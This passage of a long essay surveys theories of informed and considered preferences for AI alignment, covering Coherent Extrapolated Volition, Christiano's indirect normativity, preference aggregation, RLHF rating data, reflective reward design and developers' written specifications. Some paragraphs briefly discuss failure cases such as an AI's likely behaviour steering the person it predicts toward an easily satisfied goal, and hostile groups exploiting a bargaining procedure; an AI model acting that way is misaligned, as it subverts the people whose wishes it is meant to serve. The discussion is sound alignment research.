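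On the trusteeship solution, the actual Dana would choose between the believer and the unbeliever she might become. She wants to stay in her faith, so she would probably choose the believer. Her desire would then keep its authority mainly because she has it now, and deliberation would have shown only that keeping it need not be a mistake. If she asks an AI system to help her think about her faith, the order in which it presents the arguments could determine what she ends up believing. The system should tell her this and let her choose which arguments to consider first.

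## Coherent extrapolated volition as ideal deliberation for humanity

Dana might deliberate as well as anyone could and still end up either inside or outside her faith. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed extending this kind of deliberation to everyone alive. An AI powerful enough to remake the world would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought further, and would act where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky thought the AI's programmers had no better claim than anyone else to decide what it should do. He also didn't want to settle the question by a simple vote, because people's actual decisions often rest on mistakes.

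He uses "volition" for what a person would choose without such mistakes. If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly thinks the diamond is there, his volition is for box B, which contains it.

### The four clauses

In Yudkowsky's summary, which he calls poetic, humanity's volition is what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together.

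"Knew more" comes from informed-desire theories. In the example of the boxes, it requires only belief correction, since learning one fact changes which box Fred asks for but not his love of diamonds. In a harder example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who is asked how to program a superhuman AI. He would need years of education and answers to moral questions he has never thought of. This is closer to exposure than to belief correction, and Yudkowsky accepts that Fred might develop into any of several people who would write different programs.

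The clause "thought faster" is about deliberation. In one example, someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought he would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. The extra thought would improve only his means of getting the banana. Yudkowsky also lets the clause cover thinking with more brainpower, which goes well beyond the careful reflection Rawls describes and could change what a person wants for its own sake.

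Yudkowsky illustrates the third clause with Fred, who has decided to murder Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. An AI that can inspect Fred's mind finds that his motive is hatred and his stated reason is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition. A genetic theorist would also consider where the decision came from, but for Yudkowsky the origin matters because Fred himself would reject a decision that came from hatred. If Fred were content to be a hater, this clause would not change his wish.

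The phrase "had grown up farther together" also describes deliberation, but among people rather than by each person alone. Yudkowsky wants people extrapolated together because they become kinder partly through one another. They also corrupt one another, so the AI must separate good influences from bad ones. Yudkowsky lets the extrapolated people decide which are which. They might not want the AI, for example, to find the most appealing trash television and work out what it would do to them. Parfit left the same question open when his Deliberative Theory excluded distorting influences without listing them. It isn't obvious that people already under an influence can judge whether it is a bad one.

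None of the clauses comes from an intrinsic theory. Yudkowsky considers building in a preference for compassion over hatred, but replies that the judgement in favour of compassion comes from human minds, which the AI will examine anyway. He also distrusts lists of principles, because human psychology has hundreds of drives and an AI given ten good principles would ignore everything they left out. The drawback of this approach is that it can't rule out a wish for pointless agony unless people's own ideals would condemn it.

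### Spread, muddle and distance

Some extrapolated wishes are too uncertain or confused to act on. Yudkowsky calls unpredictability "spread". For example, whether Fred will want a banana tomorrow may depend on chance, so even an excellent model gives only a 30 per cent probability. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when Fred wouldn't want the banana if he got it but would complain if he didn't. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person today. At short distance, Fred would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the wish seemed obvious. At long distance, he would find it incomprehensible.

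The AI acts only where wishes cohere, which means that many people strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and few strongly object. Unlike in a majority vote, a minor, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might, according to Yudkowsky, lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. He gives no formula, but if the majority's wish has a strength of 1, halved for muddle, and the minority's has a strength of 5, then the majority scores 60 × 1 × ½ = 30 and the minority 10 × 5 = 50.

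Yudkowsky also makes it easier to stop the AI than to make it act. He imagines an 80 per cent probability that people's distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. This wouldn't justify filling everyone's life with cheesecake, but it would probably justify preventing people from destroying existing cheesecake. When spread and muddle are too great, a young AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

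Almost everyone, including Dana, would want help to avoid drinking bleach by accident. Humanity probably has no coherent wish about her tripe, and its wishes about her faith would conflict, so the AI should leave both alone. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) therefore doesn't sort one person's wants as the other filters do. Yudkowsky suggests it should choose a few background rules for the world rather than arrange individual lives. One of those rules might settle which of Dana's wants her assistant should act on. Humanity's ideal deliberation would then choose the filter, though nobody can say beforehand which one.

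### A first procedure that chooses the next

Yudkowsky revised the proposal within two days of writing it, and left the revision in the text. He had confused a pleasant way for humanity to live with a procedure for deciding how to live. He now wanted CEV to be only the procedure, an "initial dynamic" for finding out what people would want to replace it with. The answer might be a better method of extrapolation, a constitution, a legislature or no AI at all. He also demoted his rules about coherence, because a rule that requires broad agreement before any change is itself very hard to change. His later post *What I Think, If Not Why* gives a shorter version, in which the AI combines the conclusions that all of humanity might reach on reflection, then overwrites itself with the new code that has the most coherent support among them.

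This gives the programmers some room for error, since their procedure only has to be good enough to identify a better one. The procedure still needs a starting point, because people can't work out what wisdom is by asking what they would think if they were wiser unless they already have some idea of what "wiser" means. Yudkowsky therefore starts from terms like "knew more", which he hopes an engineer can define.

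Several acceptable first procedures might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard. Yudkowsky accepts this and isn't much troubled by it, as long as the result is a good place to live. But humanity would then be in Maya's position, with a few programmers choosing which principle it considers first. If the first definition of extrapolation gives no sensible answer, Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three attempts. Choosing among three options gives them about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3), whereas someone who tries sixteen is looking for a definition that gives the result they want.

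### The idea as a computation

In 2013, Yudkowsky explained the motivation with an analogy to chess. It's useless to tell a chess program to make good moves, or to add that good moves are wise and well informed. The programmer needs a test that a computer can apply, such as whether a position counts as a win. With unlimited computing power, a program could then play perfectly by searching every possible line of play. No real computer can do that, but engineers know what they are approximating. Yudkowsky wants a similar definition of what it means for an AI to benefit people.

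The AI starts by correcting the person's beliefs in a model of how they decide, as in the calculation for Dana's glass. It then runs that model for longer than the person could think, gives it accurate knowledge of itself, and perhaps lets it choose some changes to itself. Yudkowsky thinks Bostrom's parliament is the best method so far for combining many results.

The first step faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating values from beliefs. Running the deliberation for longer raises another problem, because more thinking is an improvement only if arguments are what change the person's mind. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, from a website where Yudkowsky set out his later views, gives the example of a rotating spiral pattern that hacks a human brain. A naive extrapolation might include the effects of such a pattern. Yudkowsky proposes extrapolating people's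 standards for valid arguments as well, so that the AI ignores anything that would change their minds without meeting those standards.

### Yudkowsky's later statement

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, last updated in 2023, restates the proposal that the AI should do what most existing people would predictably want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments at its speed, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. This version replaces the condition of becoming the people we wish we were with self-knowledge and self-control, and omits the condition of growing up together. Yudkowsky admits that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others.

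The bigger change is that Yudkowsky now thinks CEV is far too difficult for anyone's first attempt at a superhuman AI. He thinks the first one should carry out a limited task that removes the immediate danger, and its builders could agree in advance to try CEV next. Even then, CEV would probably have to run on top of a system that understands what people mean by their instructions, and that system would need one that learns goals.

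The later version also tolerates more incoherence. If people agree that they don't want a machine to turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the former and not interfere with their choice of toppings. A single person may also prefer onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Transitivity alone doesn't determine how to resolve this cycle, but Arbital lists several ways the AI could help her. It could give her the topping she picks when all three are on offer, the one she will enjoy most, or the one she would ask for after learning that her preferences are circular. It could also let her choose and only make sure that nobody has poisoned the pizza. These suggestions are sensible, but the first three might each lead to a different topping.

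### Christiano's very long deliberation

CEV is an example of what Bostrom calls indirect normativity, which means telling a machine how to find its goal instead of stating the goal. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make a goal of this kind fully precise. He imagined a particular person in an idealised setting, with an enormously powerful computer to help her think, and defined the AI's goal as whatever she would eventually settle on. In principle, a program could calculate the answer if it ran for an immensely long time. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a definition of the same type, where w is a possible world:

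U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection

The AI then takes whichever action has the highest expected U.

Yudkowsky's proposal requires many people to agree, while Christiano's starts from one deliberator, who could presumably decide to take everyone else into account. Christiano's scheme also doesn't require the AI to separate her values from her beliefs, because she does her own thinking. He would let her deliberate long enough that her views have probably settled. This assumes that they would settle, which *What are we assuming about utility functions?* lists as a separate hypothesis about human values.

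Christiano presented this as the first precisely specified goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. An AI couldn't run the deliberation, so it would have to estimate the outcome. *My plan for solving value loading* notes that exact prediction may be infeasible and that it's hard to say what would make an approximate prediction valid.

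The deliberator might also go wrong. Centuries in a strange environment could distort her values, or she might pick a future that looks wonderful from outside but is awful to live in. If we can describe these failures in advance, we must have some idea of a good outcome that doesn't depend on her verdict, so we should treat her verdict as evidence of what is good rather than the definition of it. She might even use her computer to reason about the AI waiting for her answer, and the AI's likely behaviour could then influence her towards a goal that is easy to satisfy, much as the recommender influenced Dana.

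Christiano later preferred a version that relies on people living in the real world, under the protection of their AI. Each says what they want for their own future or passes the question to someone a little further along. The AI then only has to predict people similar to those who will actually exist. However, someone far down the chain may realise that things went wrong long ago and keep quiet, because they would never have existed if the AI had taken the better path.

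### Whose volition counts

Yudkowsky would extrapolate the volition of every living human, including infants, uncontacted tribes and others with no power over the project. He leaves out animals, the dead and intelligent beings elsewhere. He argues that if we ought to care about animals, people's extrapolated wishes will include protecting them, whereas including animals from the start could lock in a mistake. We might also dislike what some animals, such as wasps, would want if extrapolated.

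Arbital acknowledges that the same argument would let the programmers extrapolate only themselves, since they too would include everyone else if that were right. Fairness and the wish to avoid a fight rule this out. Living people can object if the project ignores them, and rivals can agree on "everyone alive" without long negotiation because it is a simple group.

A reader replying on the same page doubts that people would agree on equal votes so easily. A rich person might propose weighting people by their present influence, someone old-fashioned might include everyone who has ever lived, and a parent of many children might include future generations. Equal votes would also greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. This objection seems right as a prediction about bargaining, but it doesn't show that equal votes are unfair.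 Yudkowsky wanted a rule that was both fair and easy to agree on, and a fair rule may not be easy to agree on.

### Combining people who still disagree

Yudkowsky expects extrapolation to remove many disagreements, because some rest on factual errors and others on poor thinking or on impulses that people would rather not have. *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* argues that extrapolation would instead increase disagreement, because people resemble one another more in their everyday choices than in their abstract ideals, and CEV's clause about who we wish we were relies heavily on ideals. The post therefore suggests combining people's wishes first and extrapolating afterwards.

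Full information and impartiality may not be enough to produce agreement either. In *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, Adler (2016) imagines Sarah, who sets aside her own position in society and favours much higher taxes for the sake of equality. She explains that equality fits her deepest values, which she learned from her parents. Someone with different parents could be equally impartial and rational and still disagree with her.

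Suppose three such advisors rank three policies, one as X, Y, Z, another as Y, Z, X, and the third as Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so majority voting produces a cycle. Adler looks for rules that always produce a consistent ranking, even if it leaves some options unranked. He requires that the ranking follow the advisors when they all agree, that each advisor have equal weight, and that the comparison of two options depend only on how the advisors rank those two. If the advisors could have any rankings and there are more than two options, only the Unanimity Rule qualifies. Under this rule, X is at least as good as Y only if every advisor thinks so. If even one advisor strictly prefers X and another strictly prefers Y, neither option counts as better and they aren't equally good.

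An AI that followed the Unanimity Rule for eight billion people would hardly ever rank one option above another. Yudkowsky avoids this by counting how strongly people want things, which Adler's conditions exclude. But comparing the strength of different people's wishes requires a common scale, and designers who couldn't find one for two versions of Dana will have more trouble finding one for strangers. A majority vote can work if the possible disagreements are limited enough, though Adler finds that further consistency conditions lead back to the Unanimity Rule.

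Adler's reason for equal weights also doesn't carry over to CEV. He thinks equal weights make sense if the advisors' preferences determine what is morally better. If their preferences were only evidence of what is better, some advisors might deserve more weight as experts. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that CEV makes anything right, so his case for equality has to rest on fairness. He rejects weighting people by wisdom and kindness because someone would have to decide who was wise and kind, and that person would be taking over the world by proxy.

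Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, points out that disagreement needn't mean conflict. Two people who each want an apple have a problem only if there is just one apple. With enough resources, believers and unbelievers could each live as they like. Abundance helps with people's wishes about their own lives, but many people also care about how others live. More resources can't satisfy both someone who wants Dana to leave her faith and someone who wants her to stay in it.

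### Hostile wishes

Yudkowsky makes the hopeful argument that India's and Pakistan's wishes cancel out because they hate each other, while Gandhi's and Martin Luther King's add up because both love everyone. But hatred cancels only when its targets are strong enough to oppose it. If several large groups all hate the same small minority, their wishes add up too. Yudkowsky gives extra weight to objections, which would partly protect the minority. He still calls it a real possibility that 80 per cent of humanity would be selfish even after extrapolation, and would vote for rules that let them create and torture artificial minds.

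Bostrom's parliament was supposed to help minorities, who could spend their votes on whatever they cared about most. Thomas Cederborg found that it can do the reverse. In the original version, if the members fail to reach a deal, a randomly chosen member becomes dictator. Suppose that 99 per cent of members would create a heaven worth +1 to the others, and 1 per cent would create a hell worth −100 to them. If talks fail, an ordinary member can expect

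0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

An empty universe is worth 0, so ordinary members would do better to give the hostile members all their resources in exchange for a promise not to build hell. If 2 per cent of members were hostile, the lottery's expected value would be −1.02, and ordinary members would even accept some torment to avoid it. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out the random dictator as a starting point. He added that anyone who might overlook the problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

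If nothing happens when talks fail, the threat loses its force, but hostile wishes may still win in other ways. A commenter on Cederborg's earlier post, *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, asked why the designers shouldn't just exclude fanatics, and noted that every exclusion makes the target harder to agree on. Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) widens the criticism, arguing that severe problems affect many proposals for what he calls a Group AI, which takes its goals from a group of people.

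One possible repair is to give each person a special say over wishes that concern her own treatment. In 2004, a questioner put a similar idea to Yudkowsky, asking for rights that would give people power only over themselves. He replied that a collective procedure can later choose to give everyone such rights, but an individual one can never choose to become collective. An infant's own volition might not include growing up. This is a reasonable worry about unlimited control, but it's weaker against a narrow veto on torture, which few people would ever regret including. Yudkowsky left out even short lists of rights because he thought that if he wrote down ten, he would get at least three wrong.

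His later fallback comes closer to such a list. The AI first extrapolates everyone. It then extrapolates only the project's contributors, who can accept or reject the result but not edit it. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out any part of a person's thinking that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. If they reject that result too, the AI shuts down. Yudkowsky argues that people who would act against others without asking can't complain when others leave out those parts of their thinking. The fallback works much like Harsanyi's exclusion of malice, so the proposal relies on an intrinsic theory once the deliberative one gives an unacceptable answer. It also gives the contributors a vote that nobody else has.

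### Whether anyone could check the result

Yudkowsky thinks the AI may be able to predict humanity more easily than it can predict a single person. For example, it might be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree to something, without knowing how any one of them would vote. Such a prediction might be enough for what he calls emergency first aid, though not for detailed plans. He concedes that avoiding conscious simulations might bias the results.

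Before the AI acts, a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. This restriction keeps the judge from editing the future to suit personal preferences. But Yudkowsky expects any good future to contain something that horrifies us, as the America of 2000 would have horrified most Americans of 1800. Ancient Greeks who checked their own extrapolated volition might have rejected it because it lacked glorious deaths in battle. If they hadn't checked, however, a programming error could have killed everyone. A judge can probably recognise a world full of paperclips as a failure but would be much less reliable in judging a future with unfamiliar morals.

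A Group AI may never be built. In the discussion of Cederborg's 2025 post, one commenter argued that the people who build the AI would rather have it serve their own goals than everyone's. The reply was that an AI that follows its owners' instructions wouldn't stop somebody from building a Group AI later, and that Yudkowsky's own plan involves building a more limited AI first.

Defenders of CEV can answer many of these objections by saying it was only ever a starting procedure. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that a CEV has "no moral authority" and that he wouldn't be obliged to change his opinions to match it. Arbital separately presents his theory of what "right" means. On that theory, when Dana asks what is right, she is asking what her own present outlook would lead to after extrapolation. A pill that made her approve of murder therefore wouldn't make murder right. If humanity's combined volition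 differed from hers, she could consistently think humanity was wrong.

The reply works well against critics who treat CEV as a definition of the good, and it makes small errors in the first extrapolation less serious, because the next procedure can correct them. It does little about hostility, since the first extrapolation determines who takes part in the second. Yudkowsky himself mentions that a selfish majority might vote to rewrite the procedure to include only themselves.

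## How present systems approximate informed and considered preferences

Nobody has built a system that extrapolates what humanity would want, or even what one person would want after a week's thought. Most chatbots learn from quick judgements about single answers. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person picks the better of two answers to the same request. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

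According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the available data usually consist of the requests, the candidate answers and a label showing which answer the rater preferred. They don't include what the rater believed, how long she thought or where her preference came from. An informed, deliberative or genetic filter would need at least some of that information.

### What a comparison records

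A common assumption is that the chance of a rater picking answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If raters pick A over B 75 per cent of the time, A's score must be about 1.1 higher than B's. The reward model learns the same scores whether three-quarters of the raters firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, or half firmly prefer A and the others have no opinion and pick at random.

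Raters may not be reporting what they want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers usually ask paid raters how well an answer meets some standard, such as following instructions or avoiding harm. A rater can judge that an answer is helpful without wanting it for herself, much as a dog show judge can give the prize to a breed she dislikes. When developers write the standard, they decide which features of an answer count, so training on these ratings is closest to an intrinsic theory. Training on users' own thumbs-up is closer to the actual-preference view, because a thumbs-up counts the same whether the user thought carefully about the answer or was flattered by it.

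### Ratings with no preference behind them

Political scientists have known since the 1960s that people will answer survey questions even when they have no opinion. When researchers asked the same people the same political questions months apart, many gave almost unrelated answers. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in two datasets in which raters had scored similar items on a 100-point scale.

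In PRISM, where people rate chatbots' answers, the same rater gave scores at least 15 points apart to the two items in 136 of 683 pairs of similar items. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, this happened in 240 of 673 pairs. One rater gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and a reworded version 0.

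Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 of the PRISM cases in which the same rater had scored an identical answer differently. They judged that 25, like the greetings, involved no preference at all. In another 14, the rater seemed to have constructed a preference on the spot. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These cases were chosen for their inconsistency, so the proportions don't apply to ratings in general. Many comparisons between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one are probably reliable.

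The inconsistency doesn't average out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of the requests. The scale may explain part of this, since someone who scores nearly everything at 100 is bound to be consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

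A consistency check of this kind is useful before applying any of the four theories, because a filter can't improve a preference that doesn't exist. But the check can't replace the theories, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will pass, and so will someone who consistently relies on the same false belief. Most widely used datasets don't allow even this check, because they rarely ask the same person to rate the same thing twice.

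### Giving people more information or time

The simplest way to approximate an informed-desire theory is to tell people relevant facts before they choose. Kanwal and Tran, who proposed Constructive Alignment, mention their earlier research, in which correcting students' mistaken beliefs about education changed the students' preferences. This result shows that the old preferences depended on those beliefs. If the corrections were accurate, they also give a reason to trust the new preferences more.

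Raters can also be wrong about the AI. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) argues that people judge a machine's behaviour partly by what they think it can do. Suppose a robot can take a short path along a ledge or a longer path across a field. A rater who assumes the robot never slips will prefer the ledge. If the trained robot will slip, she should have preferred the field. In an experiment in the paper, changing people's beliefs about the machine changed their preferences, so developers could improve some ratings just by describing the machine accurately.

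Instructions to raters can also be designed to help the algorithm rather than the rater. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments that randomly assign people to an ordinary condition or to one that encourages a particular way of comparing two stretches of behaviour. Some people are taught to add up the rewards collected along the way, and others to judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. The experiments also test different wordings of the question. The purpose is to make people's answers fit the formula that the algorithm assumes, which could make their preferences easier to infer but wouldn't make those preferences any better informed about the rater's own life.

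Another approach is to ask for a rating after the consequences are known. A customer may be delighted when a chatbot says that a camera has the feature she wants, but much less so when the camera arrives without it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore simulates what would happen after the AI gives its advice, and collects feedback in light of that outcome. This is close to Sidgwick's idea of accurately foreseeing the consequences of each choice. The feedback is only as good as the simulation, and the method is better suited to choices like buying a camera than to choices like becoming a parent, which may change the values of the person giving the rating.

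When a system can't give people more information or time, it can give more weight to the choices they made carefully. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour models that treat people as using their limited time and attention sensibly. If Dana orders lunch in three seconds but spends three weeks choosing a course, such a model treats the second choice as better evidence of what she wants. This is a modest way to filter for considered preferences without predicting what an ideal Dana would want. But time is a rough measure of good thinking, because people also take a long time to decide when they are anxious or the options are nearly equal.

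Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard informed preferences as only a partial solution. Appealing to informed preferences works when someone is finding out what she wanted all along, but it doesn't help much when her values really change, because the new values may be no better informed than the old ones.

### Asking people to explain themselves

An easier method would be to ask people what they would want if one of their beliefs were false. Dana could say at once that she wouldn't drink from the glass if it held bleach. But on less obvious questions she would have to predict her own preferences, and people can be surprisingly bad at explaining even the preferences they have now.

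In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants chose which emails they would like an AI to help them write, then explained why. They often mentioned quality and personalisation, but neither predicted their choices. They also seem to have overestimated the importance of urgency and underestimated that of effort. The researchers suggest that urgent emails are easier to remember, and that urgency sounds like a more respectable reason for using AI than not wanting to do the work.

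*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared two ways of telling an AI what one wants. Participants wrote instructions and also made choices from which the AI could learn. As few as two choices predicted their preferences as well as the written instructions did. The gap between the two methods was largest among people who showed the Allais pattern, which typically involves giving extra weight to certainty in a way that standard decision theory forbids.

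So replacing someone's choices with her words may not bring a system closer to her considered preferences. But a system that predicts her choices well will also reproduce choices she would take back. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, first made the choices that Allais predicted, then decided on reflection that he had made a mistake. Allais thought there was no mistake. Both men had reflected at length, so their disagreement shows how hard it is to tell whether a change in someone's preferences is a correction.

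### A conversation before the reward model

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested a form of guided reflection. In the first of two studies, 21 participants watched a simulated agent pick apples in a small world of four orchards, each belonging to a different agent, and judged whether it was behaving respectfully. The procedure had four steps:

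1. The system selects a varied set of examples, and the participant says what is respectful or disrespectful about each.
2. A language model guesses which features the participant is relying on and suggests others she might consider. She explains whether they matter to her, and can go back to the examples if her view has changed.
3. The system asks about further examples that it finds hard to classify.
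4. A language model reads the whole conversation and uses it to judge new cases.

Participants then labelled 50 scenarios. The system matched their labels 68 per cent of the time on cases it hadn't used, on a measure where guessing would score 50. A comparison system that received examples and explanations but had no reflective conversation scored 59 per cent. The second study asked nine people what a self-driving car should do when it can't avoid hurting somebody. The system scored 65 per cent and the comparison system scored 53.

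Of these methods, this is the most direct attempt to put a deliberative theory into practice, and the conversation changed some people's minds. Several participants began with a simple idea of respect, such as staying in one's own orchard, and added other considerations after seeing difficult examples or hearing the system's suggestions. Seven of the 21 participants in the first study went back to revise their answers, as did one of the nine in the second.

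But the scores don't show that the new views were better, because participants labelled the scenarios only after the conversation. Suppose the system asks a woman whether it matters that the agent clears up rubbish before picking apples, and she decides that it does. She then labels the scenarios accordingly, and a model given the conversation predicts her labels more accurately, whether she discovered something she cared about or just picked up the system's suggestion. The conversation may also have improved predictions by recording more of what people already thought, since the method helped even for people whose views stayed the same.

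The study was small, and its participants all came from one university. The method's main advantage was that it needed only a few examples. In the self-driving car study, a simple neural network trained on 30 of each person's labels reached 79 per cent, well above the reflective system. (In the first study, where people disagreed more about what respect requires, a similar network reached only 59 per cent.)

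A stronger test would have people label the same scenarios before the conversation, immediately after it and a month later, and would include a control group that spent the time talking about something else. It would also ask participants which set of labels they wanted the machine to follow. Blair and colleagues report no follow-up test, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted.

### Looking for the value behind the answer

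A preference for one answer over another doesn't include the reason for it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes preferences a poor basis for AI systems and institutions. Someone may put her career before her relationships out of ambition or under family pressure, and her choices look the same either way. The paper also criticises attempts to repair preferences by asking what people would want with full information, because deciding what counts as full information, or as a distorted choice, requires values from outside the preferences.

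One proposal is to use "thick models of value", which limit what can count as a value without saying which values are right. A system might count something as a value only if it matters to the person as more than a means to something else. If a user says she wants to be healthy, the system would find out whether she cares about living longer or about enjoying physical activity before making a plan. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) similarly distinguishes shallow preferences, such as liking blue sweets more than red ones, from deep values, which are things a person wants to want on reflection.

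The main example in *Full-Stack Alignment* is the moral graph, which Klingefjord and colleagues introduced in 2024. A language model interviewed a representative sample of Americans about difficult requests, including how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people wanted ChatGPT to tell her not to have one because of what the Bible says. When asked what they would pay attention to in choosing a good response, they mentioned things like giving her a chance to talk to mentors with more life experience, which people who disagreed about abortion could agree on.

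In the second stage, participants judged whether someone who moved from one value to another in a particular situation would become wiser. These judgements form the links of the graph, and an algorithm uses them to find the values that participants collectively consider wisest for each situation.

The interviews approximate a deliberative theory, since participants have to think about what lies behind their first answers. But the method also has an intrinsic element, because it excludes slogans and purely instrumental aims no matter who holds them. That exclusion probably explains some of the agreement. Someone who believes that abortion is always wrong may sincerely want the girl to consult a mentor and still think the result leaves out the most important point. *Full-Stack Alignment* treats many such positions as ideological markers. For some people they no doubt are, but others hold them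 as moral beliefs after careful thought.

Edelman and colleagues report that 89 per cent of participants agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is endorsement, which few of the other methods measure. But people can think an election was fair and still believe that the wrong candidate won. The judgements about wisdom are more relevant to whether the values improved, but they come from the same participants, soon after the same kind of interview. They don't show whether anyone held to the new value when a similar question came up in their own life.

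### Deliberating in groups

Group reflection is a small version of Yudkowsky's condition that people should have "grown up farther together". In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of people read balanced briefing materials, discuss them in small groups with a moderator, and put questions to experts. The method draws on both informed and deliberative theories because it combines information with discussion.

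It also offers some of the few long-term results. In 2019, more than 500 registered American voters spent a weekend discussing five national issues. Fishkin and colleagues surveyed them and a control group again about a year later, and found that the two groups still differed in their voting intentions and actual votes. They attribute this to greater political engagement. The weekend's effects lasted, but the changes in people's votes could still have been mistakes.

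Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) replaced the human moderator with a language model in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a public question. The model drafted several statements for the whole group, predicted how each member would rank them and selected one. Members criticised it, and the model revised it. Across experiments with more than 5,700 people in Britain, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

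A group can become less divided because its members learned from one another, or because a skilful writer found wording that hides their differences. Participants' preference for the AI's statements is evidence that they were willing to accept those statements as a summary of the group's view. It is weaker evidence that their own views had improved, especially since the model chose statements by predicting what members would like.

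### Simulating one person's answers

A system that could simulate Dana could consult the simulation far more often than Dana herself would tolerate. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours and gave the transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. The simulations matched about 69 per cent of people's answers to a large social survey. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81 per cent of their own answers, so the simulations were 85 per cent as accurate as the people themselves. Simulations based only on demographic facts were about 71 per cent as accurate.

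These simulations don't filter preferences. An accurate simulation of Dana would reach for the bleach and be as indifferent to next Tuesday's pain as the real Dana. But an AI could take a first step towards personal CEV by using the simulation as part of a filter. It might tell the simulated Dana what is in the glass, or have her consider several arguments about her faith, and see what she then says.

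The survey results give little reason to trust such an experiment, because predicting what people say now is different from predicting how they would change their minds. Researchers could test whether a system can predict changes of mind by simulating people as they were before a deliberative poll, giving the simulations the same materials and discussions, and comparing their final views with the participants'. Success would show that the system can predict the results of a weekend's reflection, but it wouldn't support predictions about centuries of reflection or show that reflecting had made the participants wiser.

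### What developers tell their models

Developers also describe in writing how their models should treat what users want. Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, Claude should consider a user's immediate desires, interpreted "neither too literally nor too liberally", and the deeper goals behind them. A user who asks Claude to fix one error in a program presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other errors it notices. This is close to belief correction because it assumes that the request is a means to something else and that the user may not know all the relevant facts.

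The constitution also asks Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing while respecting their right to make decisions about their own lives. It accepts reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. Endorsement on reflection is a deliberative test, though the document doesn't specify how much reflection is required. The concern for flourishing is harder to classify, because it adds nothing to this test if flourishing is whatever the user would want after careful thought, and it brings in an intrinsic theory if flourishing means more than that.

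Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should assume by default that a user's long-term goals include "learning, self-improvement, and truth-seeking". This default has an intrinsic element, since it attributes the same worthwhile aims to everyone without contrary evidence. If a conversation seems to be heading away from the user's own long-term goals, the model should briefly say so. Once the user understands the concern, the model should respect her decision.

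Edelman and colleagues doubt that written principles like these can guide a model reliably. In their example, a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. A model told to be helpful might supply the answers so that she passes, refuse so that she learns, or explain the ideas and let her work out the answers, and all three would fit the instruction. Longer documents narrow the choice by mentioning deeper goals and reflection, but the model still has to guess what this student would endorse if she thought about it, and she may leave before anyone finds out whether it guessed correctly.

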